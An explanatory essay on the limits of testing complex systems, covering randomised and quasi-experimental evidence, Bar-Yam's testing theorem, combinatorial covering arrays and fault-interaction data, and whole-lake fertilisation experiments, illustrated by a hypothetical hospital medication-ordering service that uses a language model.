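# Why complex systems can rarely be tested whole, and what experience of using them can and cannot show

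## What is a whole-system experiment, and what do people rely on without one?

In a whole-system experiment, someone deliberately changes something in a complete working system, in its real setting or a faithful copy, and compares the result with what happens without the change. People who run power grids, air traffic or hospitals can rarely do this. The system may have more possible states than anyone could try, a failed test may kill people or cost a great deal of money, and sometimes only one such system exists. People therefore learn about large systems mostly from using them. They compare places that adopted a change with places that did not, look back over years of operation, and investigate accidents.

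An imaginary hospital has a new medication-ordering service. It consists of a large language model (a program trained on text, which here turns a doctor's typed sentence into a structured order), a patient database, a drug-interaction checker, a pharmacy queue, and the clinicians who use them. A doctor types that a patient should switch from one blood thinner to another. The model looks up the patient's weight, kidney function and current medicines in the database and drafts the order. The checker compares the new drug with the current ones and raises an alert if two of them clash. Once the doctor signs, the order joins the queue, a pharmacist approves it, and a nurse gives the medicine. Each part has passed its own tests. The hospital wants to know whether the whole service is safe, meaning whether patients come to no more harm than they did under the old way of ordering.

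Apart from the language model, such a service would be ordinary. Most acute hospital trusts in England already prescribe electronically in at least part of their organisation, according to *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English healthcare.

### What an experiment needs

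The standard vocabulary comes from Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), which defines an experiment as research in which someone manipulates variables and observes the effect on other variables. In the hospital, experimenters would switch the service on in some wards and compare them with wards that keep the old method. Staff in both groups would count errors in the same way and with the same care. The experimenters would also have to keep other causes of error from being mistaken for effects of the service, and repeat the experiment, because one good result may be luck.

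The hard part is keeping other causes out of the comparison. Suppose the hospital starts the service in its surgical wards, where 2 orders in 100 contain an error, and keeps the old method in intensive care, where 6 in 100 do. The service will appear to have cut errors by two thirds even if it changed nothing. The type of ward is a confounder, meaning something other than the change that differs between the compared cases and also affects the outcome.

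An analyst can adjust for a confounder that somebody has thought of and measured. Random assignment also helps with the confounders that nobody has thought of or measured. If a coin decides which wards get the service, neither the severity of the patients' illness nor the enthusiasm of the head nurse can influence which group a ward joins. Any differences between the groups at the start come from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be. Campbell and Stanley think that pairing wards that look alike, instead of assigning them at random, misleads more often than it helps, particularly where the people in one group sought out the change.

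Researchers have run an experiment close to the one the hospital would want. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model built into the working record system of 16 Kenyan clinics. The model read what the clinician entered and offered advice on diagnosis and treatment without being asked. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma, who deliver much of Kenya's primary care), 52 to work with the model and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who used the model for only some patients would apply what they learned from it to the others.

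Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the model and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish any effect.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the model and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. Random assignment balances groups less reliably when there are fewer units to assign, and here the units were 103 clinicians rather than thousands of patients. A hospital that randomised a dozen wards would have even less balanced groups.

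### Here, and elsewhere

Campbell and Stanley separate two questions that are often confused. Internal validity concerns whether the change caused the result in this instance, while external validity concerns whether the effect will hold for other people, settings, and versions of the treatment or measurement. They treat internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, and they concede that the question of external validity can never be completely answered. A design that improves one often weakens the other. For example, the hospital could test its service in a simulated ward with volunteer doctors and invented patients, control nearly everything, and still learn little about how the service would work on a short-staffed Saturday night.

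The Kenyan trial was realistic, since clinicians were free to ignore the advice and nobody paid them to follow it. But its scope was limited, because all 16 clinics belonged to one private urban network that already audited its clinicians, and all used the same version of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe the result as a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

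The trial also did not settle whether the model causes rare harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths) to the model, but simulations run afterwards indicated that detecting modest differences in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. Even a well-run trial of nearly 10,000 patients therefore gives only limited reassurance to a hospital worried about the occasional fatal order.

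### Evidence without random assignment

The next strongest method is the quasi-experiment, which compares cases with and without a change that nobody assigned at random. The hospital might compare the six months before the service started with the six months after, or its own error rate with that of a neighbour that still orders the old way. Campbell and Stanley recommend such designs when a better one isn't feasible and the researcher can decide when and whom to measure but can't fully control who receives the change. The researcher must also consider what else could have produced the result, and they provide a checklist of twelve common threats for this purpose. The less plausible the other explanations are, the stronger the evidence from the comparison.

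An operating record is weaker evidence, because it consists of what people have observed of a system in ordinary use, with no one controlling the conditions. Suppose the ordering service has handled 400,000 orders in a year and staff have reported three serious errors. Without a figure for the old method, collected in the same way, nobody can tell whether three is an improvement. The count also leaves out any errors that staff didn't report, so if they were too tired to report most of them, there could have been thirty. HSSIB found that formal reporting routes do not reliably capture safety problems with electronic prescribing, and that hospitals rely on informal networks to pass them on.

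A single accident is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Campbell and Stanley write that its research equivalent, one case studied once after the event, has "almost no scientific value". They object that the investigator examines one instance in detail but compares it with others he only vaguely remembers.

That verdict is right about some questions and too harsh about others, as one case shows. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge*, by HSSIB's predecessor, HSIB, describes what happened to Ann Midson, a 75-year-old woman with incurable cancer, in March 2018. While she was in hospital over a weekend, doctors replaced her daily injections of the blood thinner dalteparin with apixaban tablets. The day after she went home, her local pharmacy dispensed her regular dalteparin, which had been ordered the week before, and she took both drugs. She had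 four more contacts with healthcare staff before a hospice nurse noticed the error, 15 days after her discharge. By then she may have had a bleed in the gut, and she died three days later.

The investigation traced a way that a patient can end up with two blood thinners, which other hospitals can now check for. A table of error rates would not have shown them this. HSIB also concluded that the event could have happened with or without the electronic system, and that a well-configured system could have prevented it. The investigators inferred both conclusions without observing either alternative. The case also doesn't show how often such events happen. The same report cites evidence associating electronic prescribing with a fall of more than 50% in medication errors, which nobody could have inferred from Mrs Midson's case.

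This ranking is mainly about internal validity. The order can change for external validity. For example, a year of records from the hospital's own wards may be a better guide to what will happen there next year than a randomised trial from another continent.

### Why complexity makes strong evidence scarce

John Sterman, who studies complex systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Learning from Evidence in a Complex World* (2006) that learning from evidence requires controlled experiments, the ability to tell rival hypotheses apart, and replication. He added that all three become harder as the system being studied becomes more complex.

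It is hard to keep a comparison group unaffected by an experiment when the parts of a complex system affect one another. If the ordering service speeds up prescribing on half the wards, the pharmacy that serves all of them may fall behind, making the comparison wards worse because of the experiment. The Kenyan researchers had a mild form of this problem. They could not fully prevent clinicians in the same building from swapping ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the model.

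Rival explanations remain possible because many things change at once. Errors drop in the service's first spring, but the cause could be the model, the two pharmacists who started in March, or the end of the flu season, since each would lead to the same drop.

Sterman illustrates the problem of replication with the climate. There is only one, so nobody can run a future with high greenhouse-gas emissions alongside one with low emissions and compare them. There are many hospitals, but a second hospital has different staff, software and patients, and the first will have changed by the time anyone repeats the test. *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* gives a more general reason why replication is difficult. Physical scientists often study strong causal relations that stay the same across contexts, which makes their findings easy to reproduce. In more complex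 subjects, the relations tend to be weaker, more numerous and more variable, and the systems themselves often change through contact with their surroundings.

Sterman's argument is strongest where the outcome is rare, the effect is slow or the system is one of a kind. It is weaker for cases like the Kenyan trial, a controlled experiment in a busy health service that narrowed the likely effect to between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more.

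### Why component tests do not settle the matter

When a whole system can't be tested, the obvious alternative is to test its parts, and good tests exist for some of them. *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) introduced PsiBench, a set of 492 medication-safety scenarios in 11 categories. The clinical pharmacology experts who wrote the scenarios also did the foundational work for a test that more than 2,000 American hospitals run on their ordering systems each year. A model that fails such a test should not be used for prescribing. The evidence for other parts can be weaker. HSSIB reports that manufacturers assess for themselves whether their prescribing software meets the standards for a place on a national purchasing list, and that some hospitals lack the skills to check.

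But suppose every test is sound and every part passes. A doctor moves a patient from dalteparin to apixaban, and the model correctly drafts one instruction to stop the old drug and another to start the new one. The database marks dalteparin as stopped as soon as the doctor signs. The checker therefore finds no other blood thinner among the current medicines in the database and correctly raises no alert. The pharmacy queue puts new medicines first, so that nobody waits for treatment, and holds cancellations until a pharmacist confirms them. Confirmation takes minutes on a quiet day, but today the queue is long, so the pharmacy keeps preparing dalteparin from the standing order and both drugs reach the ward. The nurse gives the patient both, because the ward's procedure is to give what the pharmacy has released.

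Every part met its specification. A long queue without a switch of drugs only makes some medicines arrive late, and a switch on a quiet day is harmless. The danger arises only when the two coincide. Engineers and statisticians call this an interaction, meaning an effect that appears only when two or more factors take particular values together. A factor is anything that can vary and may affect the system, so the term is broader here than in the checker's name. Mrs Midson's double dose was also an interaction, since it took both a switch in the hospital and a repeat order already under way outside it.

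A test of the software alone leaves out the clinicians and other parts of the system that affect what happens to the patient. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 pieces of advice that the model had attached to its most serious alerts. The experts rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284. Clinicians wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans with the model, but the trial found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

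Testing parts separately assumes that interactions between them are rare. Campbell and Stanley make a similar assumption about science as a whole, arguing that no one could generalise about anything if every effect depended on the exact values of everything else. The assumption is reasonable for most purposes but risky where safety is concerned, because a single bad combination may be enough to cause harm. An engineer who suspected the fault in the pharmacy queue could test for it in an afternoon by connecting the parts, filling the queue and ordering a switch. But someone has to suspect the fault first, because the possible combinations multiply far too quickly for the hospital to try them all.

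## How many tests would cover every condition, and can fewer do?

A condition is a combination of one value for each factor. If every factor has v values, each value of the first factor can be combined with each value of the second. Two factors therefore give v × v conditions, and k factors give v^k.

Suppose the hospital's engineers name 12 factors that might affect the ordering service: the type of order, how the doctor words it, the patient's kidney function, weight and number of current medicines, the ward, the shift, the length of the pharmacy queue, the number of pharmacists on duty, the load on the database, the version of the language model, and where the list of current medicines came from. If each factor can take four values, there are 4^12, or 16,777,216, conditions. At one minute per test, day and night, testing them all would take 32 years. With 15 factors, it would take about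 2,040 years.

Running a thousand copies of the service side by side would finish the 12-factor job in 12 days, but adding just five more factors would cancel that speed-up, because it would multiply the number of tests by 4^5, or 1,024.

The order of events, which mattered in the pharmacy's double dose, multiplies the count again. Suppose there are five events: the doctor signs, the database updates, the checker looks for clashes, a pharmacist confirms the cancellation, and the pharmacy prepares the next dose. These can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If every order were possible in every condition, the 32 years would become about 3,800.

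Many orders can't occur, since nobody can confirm a cancellation before a doctor has asked for it. Ruling these out often still leaves too many to test. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a laptop system with eight startup steps, five of which involved plugging in a device. Eight steps can be ordered in 40,320 ways. The testers removed the impossible and redundant orders, but about 7,000 remained, far too many to test when people had to connect the cables by hand.

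### Bar-Yam's theorem

Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute gave this problem a general form. Bar-Yam (2013), in *The Limits of Phenomenology*, considers observers who may watch how a system responds but may not look inside it, and who want a complete description of its behaviour. He proves that the description needs

I_S = I_A × 2^(I_C) bits.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. I_C is the number of bits needed to say which condition the system is in. A factor with four values takes two bits, so the hospital's 12 factors take 24, which again gives 2^24, or 16,777,216, conditions. I_A is the number of bits needed to say what the system did. If the observers record only whether the patient received the right medicines, I_A is 1, and if they distinguish 16 outcomes, it is 4. I_S is the length of the whole description.

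In the proof, the observers agree on a numbered list of conditions, so they need to write down only the action that followed each one. This list of actions has 2^(I_C) entries of I_A bits each. We assume nothing about how the entries are related, so any possible list could be the true one, and a shorter code would have too few messages to give each list its own.

Only one of the two quantities on the right affects the number of tests. Distinguishing 16 possible outcomes instead of two makes the description four times as long but requires no extra tests. Adding two bits to the conditions, which is one more four-valued factor, also makes the description four times as long, but it requires four times as many tests.

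At one bit per outcome, the hospital's complete description would fill only about two megabytes, but collecting it would take 32 years. In larger cases, even storage is impossible. Bar-Yam considers a person who reads and answers a short written text. At roughly one bit per letter, a few sentences contain more than 200 bits, and a table of responses to every such text would exceed 10^60 bits, which he compares with the number of atoms in 1,000 suns. The ordering service has the same problem because its language model reads typed sentences. The engineers' four values for "how the doctor words it" represent a set of possible wordings of that size.

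Bar-Yam's engineering example is the computer chip. Each input pin is on or off, so it contributes one bit to I_C, and he argues that nobody could adequately test a chip with more than 200 bits of input. The socket for Intel's Pentium processors had 273 pins, and he connects the faulty Intel chips of the 1990s with the impossibility of testing so many combinations. The pin count is a rough measure, because some pins carry power or outputs, and because a processor has memory, so its response also depends on earlier inputs. Still, even half the pins would give far more combinations than anyone could try.

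Bar-Yam concludes that people who study complex systems need models, by which he means compact accounts of a system that give its response in conditions nobody has observed. Each observation then tests the model rather than just filling one line of an enormous table. He adds that people who claim to work without models use them anyway. A researcher who compares treated with untreated patients and ignores what they had for breakfast has assumed that breakfast doesn't matter. Someone who tests a system at low and high load and expects medium load to fall in between has assumed that the response is smooth. Such assumptions may be reasonable, but Bar-Yam objects that people adopt them without testing them.

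### How structure reduces the count

The theorem is correct, and as Bar-Yam notes, logicians already knew it as the size of a truth table. But the length I_S is a minimum only where the response in one condition gives no information about the response in any other, and hardly any system that people build or study is like that. For example, the one-line rule "Raise an alert if two blood thinners are active" correctly describes the drug checker in millions of conditions.

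Bar-Yam makes the same point in a corollary. He estimates that about 10^31 bits would describe a human being completely, down to the limits that physics sets. That is far fewer than the 10^60 bits in the table of responses to short texts, so the responses can't all be independent, and a shorter description must exist. The corollary doesn't give the length of that description or a way to find it. The theorem rules out learning a complex system's full behaviour from observation without assumptions about its structure, but it leaves open how much a tester can learn by assuming some structure and checking the assumption.

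Bar-Yam describes how chip designers solved their testing problem through design for testability. They divide the chip into modules with few enough inputs to test separately, and they make the connections between modules testable as well. Two hundred on-off inputs together have about 10^60 conditions, whereas ten modules with 20 inputs each have about a million conditions apiece, or about ten million in all, which automatic equipment can work through. Signals from neighbouring modules count among a module's inputs, so designers have to keep the connections few.

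The saving depends on the modules affecting one another only through connections the engineers have tested. If the hospital's 12 factors fell into three independent groups of four, 3 × 256 = 768 tests would cover all the conditions in each group and take under 13 hours. But the factors don't divide into independent groups. The length of the pharmacy queue is not an input to the drug checker, yet a long queue can delay the drugs until the checker's correct answer is useless.

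The hospital could change the design instead of searching for such cases. If the pharmacy software blocked the release of a new blood thinner until someone confirmed that the old one had been cancelled, the length of the queue could no longer cause both drugs to be sent to the ward. Patients might then wait longer for treatment on busy days. Bar-Yam warns that modular design can't easily be applied to every system, and it would be hard to apply in a hospital, where all the wards share a database, a pharmacy and many of the staff.

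### Covering combinations instead of conditions

Combinatorial testing makes a weaker assumption about structure, that failures seldom require many factors at once. The tester doesn't need to know which factors affect one another. If every failure depends on the values of at most two factors, a set of tests that includes every pair of values from different factors will trigger every failure, even if it covers few of the complete conditions.

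Three factors with two values each make eight conditions. For example, the queue may be short or long, the order may be for a new drug or a switch, and the shift may be day or night. The three factors form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 12 combinations to cover. Each test covers three of them, one from each pair, so at least four tests are needed.

Four tests are also enough. Each combination of queue and order gets one test, which leaves only the shifts to choose. If the first test is on the day shift, the second must be on the night shift, because both have a short queue and short queues must be tested on both shifts. The third must also be on the night shift, because it has the same order type as the first, and that type needs both shifts too. The fourth goes on the day shift, because its queue and order type have so far been tested only at night.

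| Test | Queue | Order | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | New drug | Day |
| 2 | Short | Switch | Night |
| 3 | Long | New drug | Night |
| 4 | Long | Switch | Day |

Any two columns now contain all four combinations of values. This property is called 2-way coverage, and a table built to achieve it with few tests is called a covering array. In general, a test set has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any t factors occurs in at least one test. Test 4 would expose the pharmacy queue fault, which requires only a long queue and a switch. If the fault also required the night shift, when fewer pharmacists are working, none of the four tests would expose it.

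The same counting works for the full service. Twelve factors form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 66 × 16 = 1,056 value pairs. Each test covers 66 of them, so the hospital needs at least 1,056 / 66 = 16 tests.

Sixteen tests are too few, because they could cover every pair of values only if no pair occurred twice. Each value of a factor would have to appear in exactly four tests, once with each value of any other factor. For each of the 12 factors, three of the other 15 tests would therefore have the same value as the first test, which makes 36 matches in total. With 36 matches among 15 tests, at least one test must match the first in two or more factors, and that repeats a pair. But 26 tests are enough. Colbourn (2013) gives an array of 26 tests that covers all pairs of values for 15 four-valued factors, and deleting any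 three columns leaves an array for the hospital's 12. At a minute each, the tests take less than half an hour.

Higher levels of coverage require more tests. Covering all combinations of values for every four factors would take at least 4^4 = 256 tests, and for every six at least 4^6 = 4,096. According to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, the number of tests grows in proportion to v^t × log n, where v is the number of values per factor, t is the number of factors combined, and n is the total number of factors. The exponent is now t, which the tester chooses, while n, the exponent in the original count, appears only inside a logarithm.

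*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues, 2020) shows how slowly the number of tests grows. Its program for constructing arrays needed nine tests to cover every pair of values among four factors with three values each. For 12 such factors it needed 16, although the number of conditions rose from 81 to 531,441.

Testing only small combinations of settings saves the most tests in large systems. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a panel of 34 on-off switches, which has 17 billion possible settings. Each test covers one combination of positions for every group of three switches, and there are 5,984 such groups, so 33 tests are enough to cover every combination of positions for any three switches. Covering every combination for any four takes 85. They also describe a phone app that must run on 172,800 configurations of the Android operating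 system. At 15 minutes per configuration, testing them all would take 24 staff-years and cost more than $3 million. Covering all pairs of settings takes 29 configurations, and covering all combinations of four settings takes 625.

Tests chosen at random soon cover most combinations, but they take much longer to cover the last few. For ten factors with four values each, the NIST guide's array covers every combination of values for any three factors in 151 tests, while random selection needs more than 900.

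Some pairs of conditions are impossible, such as a baby on the neonatal ward who weighs 80 kilograms. A tester who simply deletes a test containing such a pair also loses the other 65 pairs in it, some of which may occur in no other test. The software that constructs arrays therefore has to be given the restrictions from the start. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with 36 combinations of operating system, browser, network and database. One restriction rules out two of them, and nine of the remaining 34 cover every valid pair.

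### How many factors does a failure need?

This arithmetic is useful only if failures involve few factors, which can't be proved mathematically because it depends on the kinds of mistake people make when they build systems. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined records of actual failures and counted the conditions that had to hold together to trigger each one. In their example, a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes, which counts as two conditions.

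They analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and processing scientific data. They compared these with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. No failure in any of these records needed more than six factors to trigger it. In the NIST guide, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei added figures for network security software and for an aircraft collision-avoidance program into which researchers had deliberately put errors. The table shows the percentage of failures that combinations of up to the given number of factors could trigger. A dash marks a missing figure.

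| System | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | – | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

One or two factors trigger most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more, a pattern that Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call the interaction rule. Testers can therefore aim to cover every combination of a few factors instead of every condition. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo give the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, which has 10^20 conditions. There are 4,845 ways to choose four inputs and 10,000 combinations of values for each choice, so there are 48,450,000 four-input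 combinations to cover. Each test covers 4,845 of them, which means at least 10,000 tests. Because some repetition is unavoidable, they estimate about 20,000, which would take two weeks at one minute each.

The table also shows why testing only pairs, the most common form of the method and the one that needs the fewest tests, is risky for a critical system. Testing pairs would have missed 3% of the medical-device failures, but 38% of those in network security software and nearly half of the errors planted in the collision-avoidance program.

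It is less clear why the rule should hold. Programs may contain few places where many factors meet. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined 7,685 decision points in aircraft software and found that 74% depended on one variable and 98% on three or fewer, although one depended on 19. But most of the failure records show more complex interactions than these decision points would suggest. Kuhn and his co-authors propose that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the remaining faults take more factors to trigger. The records don't consistently support this. The recalled medical devices had already been on the market, yet their failures were among the easiest to trigger. If the proposal is right, the faults that remain in the hospital, where every part has already passed its own tests, may be the complicated ones.

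### Later evidence

Some later work supports the rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, reports several studies in which covering combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it can't guarantee finding every defect. These studies require systems small enough to test exhaustively, so they don't show whether the result holds for much larger ones.

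Qin and colleagues evaluated 295,624 test sets on eight open-source projects and compared various measures of each set with the faults it detected. The share of value combinations that a test set covered was a valid predictor of how well it found faults. This is good evidence that covering more combinations helps, but it doesn't show how many factors are enough. Qin and colleagues still rely mainly on the early failure studies for that.

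The least favourable evidence comes from a study of train control software. Ahmed and colleagues took 37 programs from a system built by Bombardier Transportation in Sweden and made 1,368 faulty versions, each with one small change, such as a different constant, a reversed connection or the wrong kind of timer. On average, tests covering all pairs of input values detected 52% of a program's faults, and tests covering all combinations of four values detected 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results ranged from no faults detected in some programs to all of them in others.

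Ahmed and colleagues suggest that faults may involve more interaction than earlier work indicated, but their results have other possible explanations. The programs run in a continuous loop and contain timers, so some faults may appear only after a delay or a particular sequence of inputs, however many values the tests combine. The four-factor tests also left about 12% of the code's branches unexercised on average, and a test can't expose a fault in code it never runs. Some of the altered programs may have behaved exactly like the originals. The faults were also artificial, although earlier research had found that tests that catch artificial faults tend to catch natural ones. Still, the study shows that a complete set of four-factor combinations can miss more than a third of the faults in real industrial software, a larger share than the table above would lead one to expect.

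A smaller study, *Towards an Automated Unified Framework to Run Applications for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2019), also reports that pairwise tests were not enough to trigger most of the failures in the application it examined. Its five-factor test set contained several hundred invalid configurations that were not explained by a smaller combination. Five is within the limit of six, so this result is evidence against relying on pairs but not against the broader rule.

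### What covering arrays miss

The failure records behind the rule are incomplete. The study of medical devices covered 342 recalls, but only 109 of the reports gave enough detail to show how many factors were involved. Of those 109 failures, 106 needed no more than two factors. The rule holds if the other 233 recalls were similar, but if all of them needed three or more factors, the share explained by one or two would fall from 97% to 31%. The true share is probably much nearer 97%, but the recalls with missing details may not be typical, because nobody could have recorded the conditions of a failure they couldn't reproduce.

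Failure records have a further bias because they include only faults that have already caused a failure. If each factor has four equally common values, a particular combination of two factors turns up in one order out of 16, and a particular combination of nine in one out of 262,144. Faults that need many factors will therefore be scarce in any record, whether or not they are scarce in the software. A busy system will still encounter them, since a hospital with 400,000 orders a year would see that nine-factor combination about three times every two years.

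Sequences of events are a recognised gap. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo claim that covering the right combinations is equivalent to exhaustive testing only if the software doesn't depend on complex sequences and its variables have few values. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, whose software locked up after a complicated series of events. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later developed arrays for sequences, in which any three events occur in every possible order, though other events may come between them. For the hospital's five events, eight tests achieve this, while testing every order of all five would take 120. Running each of the eight with all 26 tests of the earlier array would take 208 tests, or about three and a half hours. The laptop system with the five plug-in devices took 19 tests. Such arrays cover the order of events but not the time between them, which matters in the pharmacy.

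Continuous values cause a different difficulty. Kidney function is measured on a scale, which the engineers have to reduce to four values. They divide the scale into ranges within which they expect the service to behave identically, then choose a value from each. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei show how this can miss a mistake, using the example of a cash machine that should allow withdrawals of up to $300. If the programmer wrote "less than 300" instead of "300 or less", a test at exactly $300 reveals the mistake, but a test at $305 does not. Testers therefore choose values at and beside each boundary, but this increases v, which the guide advises keeping below eight or ten.

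Whatever the value of t, the method can miss a failure if the range tested for even one factor is badly chosen. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a failure with only one trigger, a horizontal velocity higher than its predecessor, Ariane 4, had reached. Testing every combination of six factors would not have caught it if the velocities tested had come from Ariane 4.

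Someone also has to name the factors. If the hospital's engineers don't think of the pharmacy queue, they will probably run all their tests on a quiet system with no queue, and the fault will never appear. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes bugs that depend only on direct factors from bugs that also depend on indirect ones, which are much harder to reproduce and tend to involve more factors. It concludes that combinatorial tests can find these bugs with high assurance, provided that the indirect factors are present during testing. For the ordering service, that means testing with a full queue, a loaded database and too few pharmacists. NIST is also developing measures of how well a test set covers the conditions that a system will meet, including for autonomous systems (*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*,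 2016), but these measures also depend on someone's list of factors.

For each test, someone must know what the system should have done. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this the most glaring problem, since test inputs are of little use without the correct answers. The simplest solution is to look only for crashes, but that would miss the double dose, which involved no crash and would have left every screen looking normal. A better one is to write rules into the software that must always hold, for example that the pharmacy never has two blood thinners released for the same patient. Rules of this kind found 80% to 90% of the errors in work on smart cards that the guide cites. The hospital can check such a rule automatically in thousands of tests, but the rule covers only the kind of harm its writer had in mind. A pharmacist has to judge whether the language model has interpreted an unusually worded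 order correctly, and at ten minutes each, the minimum of 256 four-factor tests would take more than a week of full-time work.

Finding faults is also different from measuring how often a system fails. A covering array includes rare and common combinations alike, because its purpose is to trigger as many faults as possible with few tests. The engineers might repair ten faults that would each have appeared once in a century and miss one that appears every Saturday night. Even if all 26 tests pass, the engineers can't use that result to estimate how many of next year's 400,000 orders will go wrong.

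## What has happened when people did experiment on whole systems?

Even if the hospital had only a handful of conditions to try, it might be unable to experiment on the whole service.

There may be only one copy of a system, or too few to compare. *Quasi-Experimental Designs* (2013), a chapter on the design of ecological studies, describes a project in the Kluane forest of northern Canada that used plots of one square kilometre. Every year, ecologists spread 55 tons of fertiliser from the air on each of two plots, and they left three others untreated. But only one plot had an electric fence against predators and no other treatment, and only one had both a fence and extra food. The ecologists also chose the plots largely by road access, so they couldn't assign the treatments at random.

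A failed test may also do harm. A hospital could learn how its wards cope with a power cut by switching off the supply, but patients on ventilators might die if the generators didn't start.

Some changes are very hard to undo. Where farming has overloaded the soil with phosphorus, the nutrient keeps washing into lakes and feeding algae. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter concludes that only substantial changes in soil management could reverse the damage.

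Other effects take years to appear. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (Schindler, 2012) describes Rostherne Mere, an English lake where phosphorus fell by at least two thirds after people reduced its sources. Twelve years later, algae had not declined correspondingly. Nobody knew whether they declined after that, because the scientist monitoring the lake had retired.

Treated and untreated parts of a system can also affect each other. An ecologist may want to compare a fertile patch of land with a barren one, but if the patches are small, predators from the fertile patch will also hunt in the barren one. Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, gives this "spillover predation" as a reason why some experiments can't simply be made smaller.

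Finally, people behave differently when they know someone is testing them. If the hospital announces an audit of this week's orders, doctors will probably read the language model's drafts more carefully than usual, and the service will look safer than it is.

### Fertilising whole lakes

In the late 1960s, biologists disagreed about the cause of eutrophication, the overgrowth of algae in a lake that receives too many nutrients. Sewage and fertiliser contain both phosphorus and nitrogen, but many North American scientists thought that carbon might limit the growth of algae. Researchers at the Experimental Lakes Area, a group of remote lakes in northwestern Ontario, tested these ideas by fertilising entire lakes.

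In 1973 researchers hung a plastic curtain across Lake 226. They added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus only to the northern half, where algae grew several times as much (Garner, Taranu and colleagues, 2025, *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series*). They stopped adding nutrients in 1980, and within a few years the lake had returned to its earlier state.

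The curtain leaked several times, and a forest fire added more phosphorus. Algae increased in the southern half as well. The critics Lewis and Wurtsbaugh attributed this to nitrogen, while Schindler blamed the leaked phosphorus. The leak doesn't undermine the main result, because phosphorus crossing the curtain would have made the halves more alike, but it makes the southern half poor evidence about nitrogen alone. Lake 302 provides better evidence. For six years researchers added nitric acid, which contains nitrogen, to one basin and sulphuric acid to the other, and saw no sign that the nitrogen fed algae.

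The longest experiment began in 1969 in Lake 227, which covers five hectares and is at most ten metres deep. *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (Schindler, Hecky and colleagues, 2008) describes its first 37 years. The researchers kept phosphorus roughly constant and reduced nitrogen in steps.

| Years | Nitrogen added (kg per year) | Phosphorus added (kg per year) | Question |
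|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1974 | 249–308 | 20.7–24.8 | Does a shortage of carbon limit algae? |
| 1975–1989 | 110 | 19.8–23.6 | Does scarce nitrogen favour species that can take it from the air? |
| 1990–2005 | 0 | 23.6–31.9 | Does cutting off nitrogen reduce algae? |

In the first period the algae showed signs of severe carbon shortage for most of each summer, yet they still grew in proportion to the phosphorus. Within weeks of the cut in nitrogen in 1975, cyanobacteria that can take nitrogen from the air appeared in large numbers. Cyanobacteria are microbes that grow much as algae do, and the researchers counted the two together. After 1990 the lake stayed green with no added nitrogen. The average mass of algae did not differ significantly between the three periods.

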